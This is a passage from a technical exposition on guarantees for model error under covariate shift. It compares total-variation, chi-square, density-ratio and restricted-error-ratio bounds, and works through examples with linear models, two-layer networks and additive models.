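The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no overlap. To bound the target error with it, start from

E_Q[h²] − E_P[h²] = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) h(x)².

Leaving out the inputs where Q(x) is below P(x) can only make the sum larger. On the others, h² is at most B² and the differences Q(x) − P(x) add up to TV. Therefore

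E_Q[h²] ≤ E_P[h²] + B² · TV.

In the household survey that missed the richest 1%, C is infinite but TV is only 0.01. With B = 1 and a source error of 0.02, the target error is at most 0.03. TV also distinguishes a slight shift from a complete one. It is 0.01 when the uniform distribution on [0, 1] moves to [0.01, 1.01], and 1 when it moves to [1, 2].

The drawback is that the added term doesn't shrink as the model improves. In the lightning table, TV is 0.34, so this bound allows a target error of up to 0.36, compared with 0.0625 under the ratio bound. For a model with no source error, this bound still allows a target error of up to 0.34, while the ratio bound guarantees zero.

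### Ignoring the rarest inputs

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound that combines the two approaches. For any threshold t > 0,

E_Q[h²] ≤ t · E_P[h²] + B² · Q(w > t),

where Q(w > t) is the target probability of inputs whose ratio exceeds t. On inputs with w ≤ t, the derivation of the ratio bound works with t in place of C. On the rest, h² is at most B². The bound holds for every t, so an analyst who knows w can choose the t that gives the lowest limit. In one of their examples, P is uniform over n values and Q is uniform over the same n values plus a new one. C is infinite, but setting t = n/(n + 1) leaves an added term of only B²/(n + 1).

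For classifiers, which are simply right or wrong, Aaronson and colleagues use the ε-weight ratio, which they take from Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner:

ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P(A)/Q(A) over all sets A with Q(A) ≥ ε.

Without the minimum size ε, ρ would be 1/C. The minimum excludes sets that are rare in deployment. In the household survey, the worst set with a target probability of 0.02 consists of the missing 1% and another 1% from below the income limit. Its source probability is about 0.0101, so ρ(0.02) is about 0.5. But ρ(0.01) is 0, because the missing households alone make up a set of that size.

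Their theorem concerns a well-specified class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose ρ(ε) is positive and the number of labelled source examples is at least

c · (VC dimension) / (ε ρ(ε)) · log(1 / (δ ε ρ(ε))),

where c is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of target inputs.

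The proof considers a classifier whose target error exceeds ε. By the definition of ρ, its mistakes have source probability at least ε ρ(ε). The classical theorem for a single distribution gives the number of examples needed to rule out every classifier with that much source error. In the survey, guaranteeing at most 2% error on all households therefore takes roughly twice as many examples as it would without the shift.

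Aaronson and colleagues add that the theorem does not cover most of the shifts that matter in practice, because ρ(ε) may be 0. This happens whenever inputs absent from training have a target probability of ε or more. In the yellow-pixel example, ρ(ε) is 0 for every ε.

### The chi-square bound

The chi-square divergence is the variance of w under P:

χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²] = E_P[w²] − 1.

If Q has no mass outside the support of P, the difference between the two errors is E_P[(w − 1)h²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

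E_Q[h²] ≤ E_P[h²] + √(χ² · E_P[h⁴]).

When |h| ≤ B, E_P[h⁴] is at most B² · E_P[h²], so the added term is at most B√(χ² · E_P[h²]). Unlike the total-variation term, this goes to zero with the source error, but slowly. Cutting the source error to a hundredth cuts the added term only to a tenth. (Simchowitz and colleagues also have a chi-square bound designed for additive models.)

The table compares the limits for four shifts from earlier sections, with B = 1 and a source error of 0.02. "None" means the limit is 1 or more. The threshold column uses the best t for each shift, and the last column gives the largest possible target error.

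| Shift | Ratio bound | Total variation | Threshold | Chi-square | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, west to east | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Survey missing 1% of households | none | 0.03 | 0.03 | none | 0.03 |
| 100 features, each slightly less variable | none | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Yellow pixel | none | none | none | none | 1 |

With 100 features, the ratio bound allowed a target error of 750, and the chi-square bound lowers this to 0.35. But χ² is infinite for the survey, as it is whenever Q puts any mass outside the support of P. For the yellow pixel, no better measure of the distance between P and Q could help, because a model with a source error of 0.02 can be wrong on every target image.

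### Errors of any size

Many models predict quantities with no natural maximum, such as income or rainfall. Suppose Q is P with 1% of the probability moved to a single point that P never produces. Let h be 100 at that point and 0 everywhere else. The source error is 0, and the target error is 0.01 × 100² = 100. If h were 1,000 at that point, the target error would be 10,000, but TV would still be 0.01.

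The total-variation bound is still correct here, and with B = 100 it gives a limit of exactly 100. But a developer can't learn B from the source data, which contain nothing about the new point. Clipping the predictions to a fixed range limits f, but h = f − f* also depends on the true function f*, so clipping gives a value of B only if the true values have a known range too. The ε-weight ratio doesn't help either, because it concerns how often a model is wrong, and this model is wrong on only 1% of target inputs.

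It is also not enough for P to cover every input. If w is unbounded, an error confined to the set A where w exceeds some large number M is more than M times larger under the target distribution than under P. A finite χ² doesn't prevent this, because the chi-square bound also contains E_P[h⁴]. If the error is constant on A and the source error is 0.02, E_P[h⁴] equals 0.0004/P(A), which grows without limit as P(A) shrinks.

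### Errors that cannot concentrate on rare inputs

One way to get a bound without B is to assume that, for some constant K, every possible error function satisfies

E_P[h⁴] ≤ K · (E_P[h²])².

Simchowitz and colleagues use the term hypercontractivity for conditions of this kind. Substituting it into the chi-square bound gives

E_Q[h²] ≤ (1 + √(K χ²)) · E_P[h²].

The target error is again at most a fixed multiple of the source error, and the multiple can be finite when C is infinite.

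K measures how far the error can concentrate on rare inputs. If h is constant on a set with source probability p and 0 elsewhere, then E_P[h⁴] is 1/p times (E_P[h²])², so the condition rules out such errors on any set with probability below 1/K. If P in the previous example gives the special point a probability of 0.0001 instead of zero, then C is 100 and χ² is about 0.98. An error confined to that point needs K = 10,000, which gives a multiple of about 100, and the actual error grows by a factor of 100. With K = 3, the condition rules out that error and the multiple is only about 2.7.

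For linear models on normally distributed inputs, K = 3 for any number of features. If the features are jointly normal under P, a linear h is normal too, and the fourth moment of a normal variable is at most three times the square of its second moment. For the shift with 100 slightly less variable features, the multiple is about 5, compared with C = 37,600. Even 5 is higher than necessary, because a linear error can't grow when every feature becomes less variable.

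The earlier bounds in this section apply to any error up to size B, but the multiple in this one applies only to errors of certain shapes. If F contains every function and P is continuous, F contains errors concentrated on arbitrarily rare sets, so no finite K works. Taking K = 3 for a linear model assumes that the true function is also linear. This assumption about the functions makes the bound finite without any change to P or Q.

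The condition still does not limit the error on inputs that never occur in training. In the original example, where P never produces the special point, both sides of the inequality are 0, so an error of 100 there satisfies it for any K. The bound fails in that case because χ² is infinite.

### Weighted training with a finite second moment

Importance weighting has a similar problem, because the weighted loss w · h² can be unbounded even when h is bounded. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes and Mohri, 2013) points out that most guarantees about learning from samples assume a bounded loss. Earlier, *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) proved a guarantee that requires only that the average of w² be finite, which is equivalent to a finite χ².

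The bound applies when the loss lies between 0 and 1, the weights are known and the model class has limited complexity. It limits how far the true target loss can exceed the weighted training loss. With n source examples, this limit shrinks roughly as n^(−3/8), compared with n^(−1/2) for bounded weights, so halving it takes about 6.3 times as many examples instead of 4. The limit is also proportional to the square root of the average squared weight.

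Whether the average of w² is finite matters in practice. In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, the source and target were both mixtures of two normal distributions, and this average was finite only if the source's standard deviation was more than about 0.71 times the target's. Weighted training learned fairly quickly when the ratio was 0.75, but at 0.3 its error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples. When the source is much narrower than the target, more data doesn't dilute the largest weights. If the target's standard deviation is ten times the source's, for example, the largest weight grows almost in proportion to the sample size.

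Unweighted training can also work under this condition, but with a weaker guarantee. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) studies kernel methods, which build a function from similarities to the training examples. If w is unbounded but the average of w² is finite, the unweighted model's target error still goes to zero as the data grow, but its bound is proportional to the square root of the bound on source error, as in the chi-square bound for limited h. For the simplest kernels, weighting improves the guaranteed rate from about n^(−1/3) to about 1/n.

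### Estimating a ratio that has no maximum

These results on weighting assume that w is known. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 show how to estimate it when it is unbounded, usually assuming that very large values are rare. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, require the source probability of w > t to fall at least exponentially as t increases. In one of their examples, inputs follow an exponential distribution in the source and a gamma distribution with twice the mean in the target. The ratio is then w(x) = x, which has no maximum but exceeds 10 for fewer than one source input in 20,000.

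Under this condition and some smoothness assumptions, they prove that a neural network can estimate w with a mean squared error of about n^(−2s/(2s+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features and s is roughly the number of derivatives that w has. This is the best possible rate for estimating smooth functions, so the lack of a maximum for w worsens the rate by logarithmic factors at most. But the rate is slow when there are many features. With s = 2, halving the error takes about 4 times as much data for 4 features and about 2,000 times as much for 40.

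Xu and colleagues also show that developers may not need the estimate. With N labelled source examples, an unweighted model's target error is at most a constant times log N times its source error, plus a small term that shrinks roughly as 1/N. The argument is similar to the threshold bound with t proportional to log N, because the exponential tail makes larger ratios too rare to matter. The model's predictions must stay within a limit, though that limit may grow slowly with N, and the true function must have a finite fourth moment. Two normal distributions with different means violate the tail condition, but a separate result covers them with a somewhat larger factor. In simulations, the unweighted model sometimes did better than models weighted by the true ratio.

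This result is more favorable to unweighted training than the kernel analysis is, mainly because an exponential tail is a much stronger assumption than a finite average of w². Both assumptions are hard to check because they depend on the rarest inputs.

Liu and colleagues avoid estimating an unbounded function directly. They replace P in the denominator with a mixture of the two distributions, which gives the relative density ratio

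φ = w / (αw + 1 − α),

where α is the share of Q in the mixture. φ can never exceed 1/α. Their method estimates φ, cuts off estimates that are too close to 1/α, and converts the result back into an estimate of w.

The cut-off is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors. With α = 0.5, a ratio of 99 corresponds to φ = 1.98, but an estimate of 1.97 converts to about 66 and one of 1.99 converts to 199. Raising the cut-off as the sample grows lets the method recover larger ratios.

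Their guarantee assumes that the average of w^m is finite for some m above 2, but the bound on the error in w shrinks with more data only if m is above 4. A nearly optimal final model also requires far more unlabelled than labelled data at every level of smoothness they consider. In the least smooth case, the number of unlabelled inputs must grow as the square of the number of labelled examples. *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) has a similar result for neural networks with a truncated estimate of the ratio. Given enough data for estimating the ratio, the rate approaches the one for bounded ratios as more moments of w become finite.

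Liu and Guo (2026), in *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation*, estimate the logarithm of the ratio with boosted decision trees, which are added one at a time to correct the remaining error. Their guarantee allows both w and 1/w to be unbounded if their tails are thin enough. It applies to the trees the algorithm produces, not only to the best trees it could have found. To get an explicit rate, they assume that each new tree removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.

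These methods handle thin overlap, where large ratios are possible but rare. They still require the support of Q to lie inside that of P, and Liu and Guo also require the reverse. In the yellow-pixel example, the relative ratio with α = 0.5 is 2 for every image in use and 0 for every training image. Even a perfect estimate would give every training image a weight of zero, so weighted training would have no data to use.

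## Measuring the shift only through the errors a model class can make

The chi-square bound with K = 3 was finite because a linear error cannot concentrate on rare inputs. A more direct approach is to consider every error that a model class allows and find the one that grows most. Dong and Ma call the growth factor of that error the restricted error ratio:

τ(P, Q, F) = the largest value of E_Q[(f − g)²] / E_P[(f − g)²] over all pairs f, g in F.

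A pair that agrees on both distributions counts as 0. A pair that agrees on P but not on Q makes τ infinite. If the true function f* belongs to F, then the learned function and f* are one of the pairs, so

E_Q[h²] ≤ τ · E_P[h²].

(A version for misspecified classes has larger constants and an extra term.)

Adding functions to F adds pairs and removes none, so τ cannot fall as the class grows. In the lightning table, τ is 1 if F contains only functions of temperature, because temperature has the same marginal distribution on both coasts. If F contains every function of the four kinds of day, τ is 3.125, the same as C.

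τ can't exceed C, because the ratio bound holds for every h. The two are equal when F contains all bounded functions, because errors can then be confined to inputs where w is close to C.

### Linear models

Let F be all functions of the form a + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d. The difference of two such functions has the same form, so h(x) = v·z, where z = (1, x₁, …, x_d) and v is the list of coefficients. The source error is then vᵀM_P v. Here M_P is the second-moment matrix, which contains the average under P of every product of two entries of z. With M_Q defined in the same way,

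τ = the largest value of (vᵀM_Q v) / (vᵀM_P v) over all v ≠ 0.

The derivative of the ratio is zero at its maximum, which gives M_Q v = λ M_P v, where λ is the value of the ratio at v. The numbers λ for which this equation has a non-zero solution v are the generalised eigenvalues of the two matrices, and τ is the largest.

Take one feature, with P = N(0, 1) and Q = N(2, 1), and let h = a + bx. The source error is a² + b². Under Q, h has mean a + 2b and variance b², so the target error is (a + 2b)² + b² = a² + 4ab + 5b². M_P is the identity matrix, and M_Q has rows (1, 2) and (2, 5). The eigenvalues solve

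(1 − λ)(5 − λ) − 4 = λ² − 6λ + 1 = 0,

so λ = 3 ± 2√2, and τ = 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. With a source error of 0.02, the target error is at most 0.117. An error proportional to 1 + 2.41x reaches this limit. An error proportional to 1 − 0.41x, which is zero near the centre of Q, instead shrinks to 0.17 times its source value.

The maximum density ratio is infinite for this shift. Total variation gives no limit either, because linear functions have no largest value B. The chi-square bound with K = 3 does work, but its multiple is 1 + √(3(e⁴ − 1)), or about 13.7. The gap between the two widens quickly as the target moves away:

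| Mean of Q | τ for linear models | Chi-square multiple with K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 2.62 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 5.83 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 157 |
| 5 | 27.0 | 465,000 |

For a large mean μ, τ is about μ² + 2, while the chi-square multiple grows exponentially in μ². The chi-square bound still depends on how unlikely the target inputs were in training, whereas for a straight line only their distance from the training inputs matters.

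A straight line that is correct at two points is correct everywhere, so τ can be finite even when P and Q have no inputs in common. For the shift from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] to the uniform distribution on [1, 2], τ is 7 + 4√3, or about 13.9. If P gives probability ½ each to −1 and 1, and Q is N(0, 1), then τ is exactly 1, because both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1.

Even for linear models, τ can be infinite. If a feature never varies in training, a linear model can give it any weight without changing the source error. The yellow pixel is such a feature, so τ is infinite for any linear model that uses it. τ can also be large when features are almost perfectly correlated in training. Suppose two features have mean 0 and variance 1 on both distributions, with a correlation of −0.9 under P and 0.9 under Q. The error h = x₁ + x₂ has a mean square of 0.2 under P and 3.8 under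 Q, so τ is 19. Dong and Ma show that, for linear models on features scaled like this, τ is at most proportional to 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the source covariance matrix. That eigenvalue is 0.1 here, and it reaches zero when the features are perfectly correlated.

### An older measure for classifiers

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had already measured shift through a model class, in their case a class H of classifiers that output 0 or 1. Their HΔH distance is

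d = 2 × the largest value of |P(f ≠ g) − Q(f ≠ g)| over all pairs f, g in H.

The name refers to the symmetric difference of two classifiers, the set of inputs where they disagree. So d compares probabilities of disagreement by their difference, while τ compares squared errors by their ratio.

To turn d into a bound, let g be the classifier in H with the lowest combined error on the two distributions, and call that combined error e. The target error of any other classifier f is at most g's target error plus Q(f ≠ g). By the definition of d, Q(f ≠ g) is at most P(f ≠ g) + d/2. And P(f ≠ g) is at most f's source error plus g's source error. Putting these together,

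target error of f ≤ source error of f + d/2 + e.

The bound is useful only if e is small, meaning that a single classifier in H does well on both distributions. This requirement is weaker than covariate shift with a well-specified class, because the labelling rule may differ slightly between source and target.

If H contains every classifier, any set of inputs is the disagreement set of some pair, so d/2 equals the total variation distance. In general, HΔH restricts total variation to disagreement sets, as τ restricts C. Like total variation, it adds a term to the bound that doesn't shrink as the model improves. Its advantage over τ is that a few unfamiliar inputs increase the bound only slightly. For example, if the classifiers output 1 above some cut-off and the inputs shift from uniform on [0, 1] to uniform on [0.01, 1.01], d/2 is only 0.01. But τ is infinite, because classifiers with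 cut-offs at 1 and 1.01 never disagree on the source and disagree on 1% of the target.

For unbounded functions, the difference between the two squared errors is a worse measure than their ratio. Multiplying f − g by 10 multiplies both errors by 100, which leaves their ratio unchanged but makes their difference 100 times larger. *Domain Adaptation: Learning Bounds and Algorithms* extends the distance of Ben-David and colleagues to other loss functions, including squared error. For squared error, this distance is the largest difference between the two errors, and over the class of all linear functions it is infinite unless M_P and M_Q are identical.

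Developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs if H has a finite VC dimension. They mark source inputs 0 and target inputs 1 and look for the disagreement set that best separates them. The guarantee then includes a sampling term, and for a VC dimension of 10, keeping that term below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 440,000 inputs from each distribution. Ben-David and colleagues say that finding the best set is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes, so people approximate it. For linear models, τ is easier to estimate because it requires only the averages in M_P and M_Q, although rare extreme inputs can distort those.

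Dong and Ma say it is still unknown when d is small for particular nonlinear classes. They expect d to be large for two-layer neural networks whenever the supports don't overlap, because such networks can distinguish source inputs from target inputs.

### Why two-layer networks get no guarantee

A two-layer network of the kind Dong and Ma study has the form

f(x) = Σ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. Each term of the sum is a neuron. With one feature, the difficulty is easy to see. For the shift from [0, 1] to [1, 2], the neuron ReLU(x − 1) is 0 on every source input and positive on practically every target input. τ was 13.9 for straight lines, and adding this one neuron to the class makes it infinite.

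Their general result assumes, for simplicity, that every input x has length 1 and so lies on a sphere. It also assumes that Q gives positive probability to inputs at least some distance ε from the support of P. Pick a point t in that far region and consider the neuron

(8/(3ε²)) · ReLU(t·x − 1 + ε²/2).

For inputs of length 1, the squared distance between x and t is 2 − 2t·x. If x is at least ε away from t, then t·x is at most 1 − ε²/2 and the neuron outputs 0. If x is within ε/2 of t, then t·x is at least 1 − ε²/8 and the neuron outputs at least 1. The neuron's output is therefore nonzero only near t, and it is 0 on the support of P.

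For example, let x be a wind direction, written as a point on a circle, and suppose the training data contain no winds from within 30° of north. With t pointing north and ε = 0.5, the neuron is about 10.7 · ReLU(t·x − 0.875). It is 0 for winds more than 29° from north and at least 1 for winds within 14° of north.

Finitely many of these bumps cover the far region. Their sum is 0 on every source input and at least 1 throughout the region. Multiplying the sum by 1,000 makes the target error a million times larger and leaves the source error at 0. If f* is a two-layer network, adding the scaled bumps to it gives another two-layer network, with zero error on P and arbitrarily large error on Q.

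Limiting the number of neurons doesn't make τ finite, because at least one bump must have positive probability under Q, and the neuron for that bump makes τ infinite by itself. Limiting the size of the weights would cap the target error, but τ would still be infinite because the source error would still be 0.

For some neural classes, agreement on P can guarantee agreement on Q. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) studies transformers, the architecture behind most language models, when they compute with fixed numerical precision. If two of these models agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on strings of every length. Roughly, this is because such a model has finitely many internal states, and strings up to that length are enough to reach them all. So if P gives each of those strings positive probability, any two models that agree on P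 also agree on Q. But τ could still be huge, because two models might differ only on strings that are extremely rare under P.

### The objection that training does not pick the worst function

The construction proves that bad networks exist, but not that training would produce one. If a neuron outputs 0 on every training input, small changes to its weights usually don't affect the training loss. Its gradient is then zero, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Training normally starts from small random weights, so a huge bump in a region with no training data would be unlikely.

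Dong and Ma's simulations give some support to this objection. They trained two-layer networks on normally distributed inputs and tested them on inputs with the same marginals but different correlations. C is infinite for any such change, but the average loss rose only about twelvefold, from 0.00105 to 0.01235. A network restricted to the additive form of the true function had almost the same loss on both distributions. So training avoided the worst functions in the class but did not find a particularly good one.

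Error outside the training distribution also depends on the function the network has to learn. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that networks trained to predict the motion of bodies under gravity did poorly at unseen masses or distances. They did better when the inputs included the nonlinear part of the force law. This added no information, but it left only a linear function to learn.

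Training favours some equally good fits over others, an effect usually called implicit regularisation. Zhao defines it as the preference that comes from the algorithm, starting point, parameterisation and training path, even without an explicit penalty. Whether this preference helps depends on the data and the architecture. The best-understood case is linear regression with at least as many features as examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts that stochastic gradient descent provably picks the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights in this case.

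Even in this case, a choice as small as how to code the inputs can decide whether the model is right in use. Suppose the correct output is 1 for every image, the top-left pixel is red throughout training and yellow in use, and the model is a + b · pixel. If developers code red as 0 and yellow as 1, gradient descent from zero gives a = 1 and b = 0, which correctly predicts 1 for yellow pixels. If they code red as 1 and yellow as 0, gradient descent gives a = b = ½, which predicts ½ for yellow pixels. Both codings give the same model class and an infinite τ.

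Anyone who relies on the objection therefore needs a guarantee about the training algorithm that covers details like these. τ does not depend on them, and Dong and Ma deliberately leave implicit bias out of their analysis. A guarantee for one algorithm also may not hold for another. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight. In this setting, gradient descent learned a linear boundary between the classes, while Adam learned a nonlinear one closer to the best possible. Adam was also more accurate under certain shifts.

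### Guarantees based on simplicity

In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) allow many parameter settings to fit the source distribution equally well. They assume the true setting is the simplest by some chosen measure R, such as the sum of squared weights, and minimise the training loss plus a multiple of R.

If R is higher for every other perfect fit than for the true function, by at least a fixed gap Δ, the excess loss under Q falls roughly as 1/n, with no condition on the density ratio. The bound includes a term for the shift, which for linear regression is proportional to the sum of the generalised eigenvalues, of which τ is the largest. In the example with N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), the sum is 5.83 + 0.17 = 6, compared with 2 without a shift. Another term is proportional to 1/Δ², because a narrow gap makes it harder to distinguish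 the true function from the other perfect fits.

Their evidence for the assumption starts with an image generator. They trained it on 200,000 pictures of circles that varied in background, colour and size. The pictures covered four of the eight possible combinations, and the generator drew the other four correctly. They then trained a small network on a simpler version of the task, copying its input near four corners of a cube, and it also copied correctly near the other four. They also trained networks to copy near the first four corners and give altered answers near the rest. These networks consistently had larger weights than the one that had learned to copy everywhere.

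This shows that the wrong networks were more complex in a case where the true function was nearly as simple as possible. Copying is linear, and the four training corners determine every linear function of three features. If we ignore the small input noise, τ for linear models on this task is about 13.9, so a linear model would have had a guarantee without any appeal to simplicity.

The theorem also excludes the networks in Dong and Ma's construction, because it requires the source loss to curve upwards in every direction around each perfect fit, and changing the height of a bump outside the support does not change the source loss. A second theorem is meant for such continuous families of perfect fits. It assumes that a fit whose R exceeds the true one's by a small amount Δ has parameters within a distance Δˢ of the true ones, for some s of at least 9. No continuous family can satisfy this,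 because R is smooth, so Δ is at most proportional to the distance r near the true parameters, and r ≤ Δˢ fails once r is small enough. Both theorems also describe the exact minimiser of the penalised loss, which gradient descent may not reach.

Source data also cannot test the simplicity assumption. If the western data include no warm wet days, they are consistent with any rule for such days. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a familiar way that simplicity can mislead. When water in the background of a photo often goes with a particular label, a classifier can rely on the water instead of the subject, and it fails when the water and the label no longer go together.

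Changing the architecture doesn't determine which fit training will find. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) studies networks with layer normalisation, a step that rescales their activations. It proves that, in a large enough network, some parameter values that minimise the training loss effectively bypass this step.

Work on how transformers generalize to long strings has mostly left out the training process. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) leaves it out because the dynamics of gradient-based training are "notoriously difficult to analyze". *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) notes that even if gradient descent found the simplest model that fits the training data perfectly, that model might be correct on long strings only if the training strings were impractically long.

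For linear regression, researchers can analyse the training algorithm itself. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) proves bounds for stochastic gradient methods and identifies cases where momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, improves accuracy on the target. It also finds learning curves that fall slowly until a critical sample size, then sharply. But τ is also easiest to calculate for linear regression, and is often finite, so a guarantee based on training is least necessary here.

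## Additive models on feature combinations never seen in training

An additive model of two features has the form f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where f₁ and f₂ can be any functions. It can fit curves that a linear model cannot, but the effect of one feature never depends on the value of the other. This restriction lets the training data determine the prediction for some feature combinations that never occur in training.

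### Three kinds of day determine the fourth

Suppose a third of the training days are cold and wet, a third are cold and dry, and a third are warm and dry. Developers then use the model only on warm wet days. Write 1 for cold and 2 for warm, then 1 for wet and 2 for dry. The source distribution covers cells (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2) of a 2×2 table, and the target distribution puts all its probability on (2,1). In an additive model, going from cold to warm changes the prediction by the same amount on wet days as on dry days, so

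f(2,1) = f(2,2) − f(1,2) + f(1,1).

If the chance of lightning is 10% on warm dry days, 5% on cold dry days and 15% on cold wet days, it has to be 20% on warm wet days. (This is the right answer only if the true function is additive too.)

The error function h obeys the same equation, because the difference of two additive functions is additive. Suppose h is 0.1 on warm dry days, −0.1 on cold dry days and 0.1 on cold wet days. Then h is 0.3 on warm wet days, so the source error is 0.01 and the target error is 0.09, nine times as large. No additive error can grow by more than this, because the square of a sum of three numbers is at most three times the sum of their squares, and the source error is a third of that sum of squares. So τ, the largest growth factor for any error the class allows, is 9, even though C is infinite.

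If we remove the cold dry days, half of the training days are cold and wet and the other half are warm and dry. The model can then add any number t to its term for warmth and subtract t from its term for dryness without changing its predictions on the training days, because the two changes cancel on warm dry days and neither applies on cold wet days. But its prediction for warm wet days rises by t, so τ is infinite. Warmth and dryness always occur together in this data, so nobody can use it to separate their effects.

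Even then, additivity limits the missing values if the true values are probabilities. The equation implies f(2,1) + f(1,2) = f(1,1) + f(2,2). With the figures above, the two missing chances add up to 25%. Neither can be negative, so the chance of lightning on warm wet days is between 0 and 25%.

Statisticians call this partial identification. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a scoring rule that advises judges on whom to release before trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The rule is fixed, so there are no data on similar people who received a different score. Their method finds all the outcomes compatible with the data and chooses the rule that does best in the worst case. When they gave heavy weight to avoiding new violent crimes, the method kept the existing rule.

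### Combinations as links in a graph

The same reasoning works for features with more values. We can draw a point for each value of each feature and link two points if that combination occurs in training. In the first example, the links form the chain wet – cold – dry – warm, so three links connect wet to warm even though they have no direct link. Adding the value of f for the first link, subtracting the value for the second and adding the value for the third gives the equation for f(2,1). Longer paths work the same way, because any path from a value of one feature to a value of the other has an odd number of links.

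If the graph is connected, meaning that a path joins any two points, the source data determine an additive function on every combination of the values they contain. If the graph has separate parts, the model can add a nonzero constant t to all the first-feature terms in one part and subtract t from all the second-feature terms there. This changes no training prediction, but it changes the prediction for every combination of a value from that part with a value from another. Dong and Ma express the same condition by requiring that no reordering of the rows and columns of the probability table split it into separate blocks.

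With ten values per feature, connecting the 20 points takes 19 links, so 19 well-chosen combinations can determine the other 81. How much errors grow depends on how the links are arranged. If only one path connects the missing combination's two points, the growth factor is the sum of 1/p over the path's links, where p is each link's probability under P. With several paths, it is the electrical resistance between the two points when each link is a resistor of 1/p ohms. The table compares three sources whose combinations are all equally likely. In the first two, the target is the missing combination whose points are the most links apart.

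| Combinations in training | Links to the target | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 19 in a staircase: (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3) … (10,10) | 19 | 361 |
| 19 forming one full row and one full column | 3 | 57 |
| All 100 | 1 | 19 |

In the last row C is 100, so additivity helps even when every combination occurs in training. In the first two cases τ is finite, but the model must still be very accurate for the bound to be useful. If h² is at most 1, a source error of 0.02 already makes the bound vacuous in both.

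*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves a related result for vision models that represent an image as a sum of one vector per concept, such as one for shape and one for colour. Two training combinations per concept value are enough to learn a linear classifier that is correct on every unseen combination. For an additive regression, two combinations per value may not be enough, because the training combinations can split into blocks with no path between them. For example, ten values of each feature could form five separate 2×2 blocks.

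### A bound on the growth

Connectedness makes τ finite, and Dong and Ma also bound its size. For two features with finitely many values, their Theorem 3.1 says that

τ ≤ 2R / λ₂.

R is the largest marginal ratio, Q(xᵢ = t)/P(xᵢ = t), over all values t of either feature. λ₂ measures how well connected the graph is. It lies between 0 and 1 and is positive exactly when the graph is connected.

The proof begins by turning the additive model into a linear one. Each value of each feature gets an indicator, which is 1 if the feature has that value and 0 otherwise. An additive error is then a weighted sum of indicators, so the source error is vᵀK_P v, where v lists the weights and K_P is the second-moment matrix of the indicators. For the first example, K_P is:

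| | Cold | Warm | Wet | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold** | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Warm** | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Wet** | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Dry** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The matrix has the marginal probabilities on its diagonal, and its other non-zero entries are the probabilities of the combinations. It is the signless Laplacian of the graph. The ordinary Laplacian, a standard tool for finding clusters in graphs, has minus signs off the diagonal. For a graph whose links only join values of different features, the two matrices have the same eigenvalues.

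Now write the error as h = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂), and let S_P = E_P[h₁²] + E_P[h₂²], with S_Q defined in the same way. Three inequalities connect the target error to the source error:

1. E_Q[h²] ≤ 2S_Q, because (a + b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b².
2. S_Q ≤ R · S_P, because each term depends on one feature only, so the ratio bound for the marginals applies.
3. λ₂ · S_P ≤ E_P[h²], as long as h₁ and h₂ have the same average under P.

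The third step needs its condition because K_P and K_Q share a direction. If h₁ is 1 everywhere and h₂ is −1 everywhere, then h is zero but S_P is 2, so without the condition no positive constant would work. But adding a number to h₁ and subtracting it from h₂ leaves h unchanged on both distributions, so the proof can choose the number that makes the two averages equal.

After dividing each entry of K_P by the square roots of the two corresponding diagonal entries, the shared direction has eigenvalue 0. λ₂ is the next smallest eigenvalue. (Dong and Ma's printed proof makes v perpendicular to the vector of 1s and −1s, without weighting by the marginal probabilities. The third step needs the weighted version, but since that is always available, the theorem holds.)

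In the first example, λ₂ is 0.5. Warm days make up a third of the source and all of the target, so R is 3. The bound is 2 × 3/0.5 = 12, and the true value is 9.

λ₂ also equals 1 minus the largest correlation, under P, between any function of the first feature and any function of the second. With two values per feature, this is just the size of the ordinary correlation. In the original lightning table, where warm wet days made up 8% of western days, the correlation between warmth and rain was −0.68. So λ₂ is 0.32, and since the marginals are equal, the bound is 6.25.

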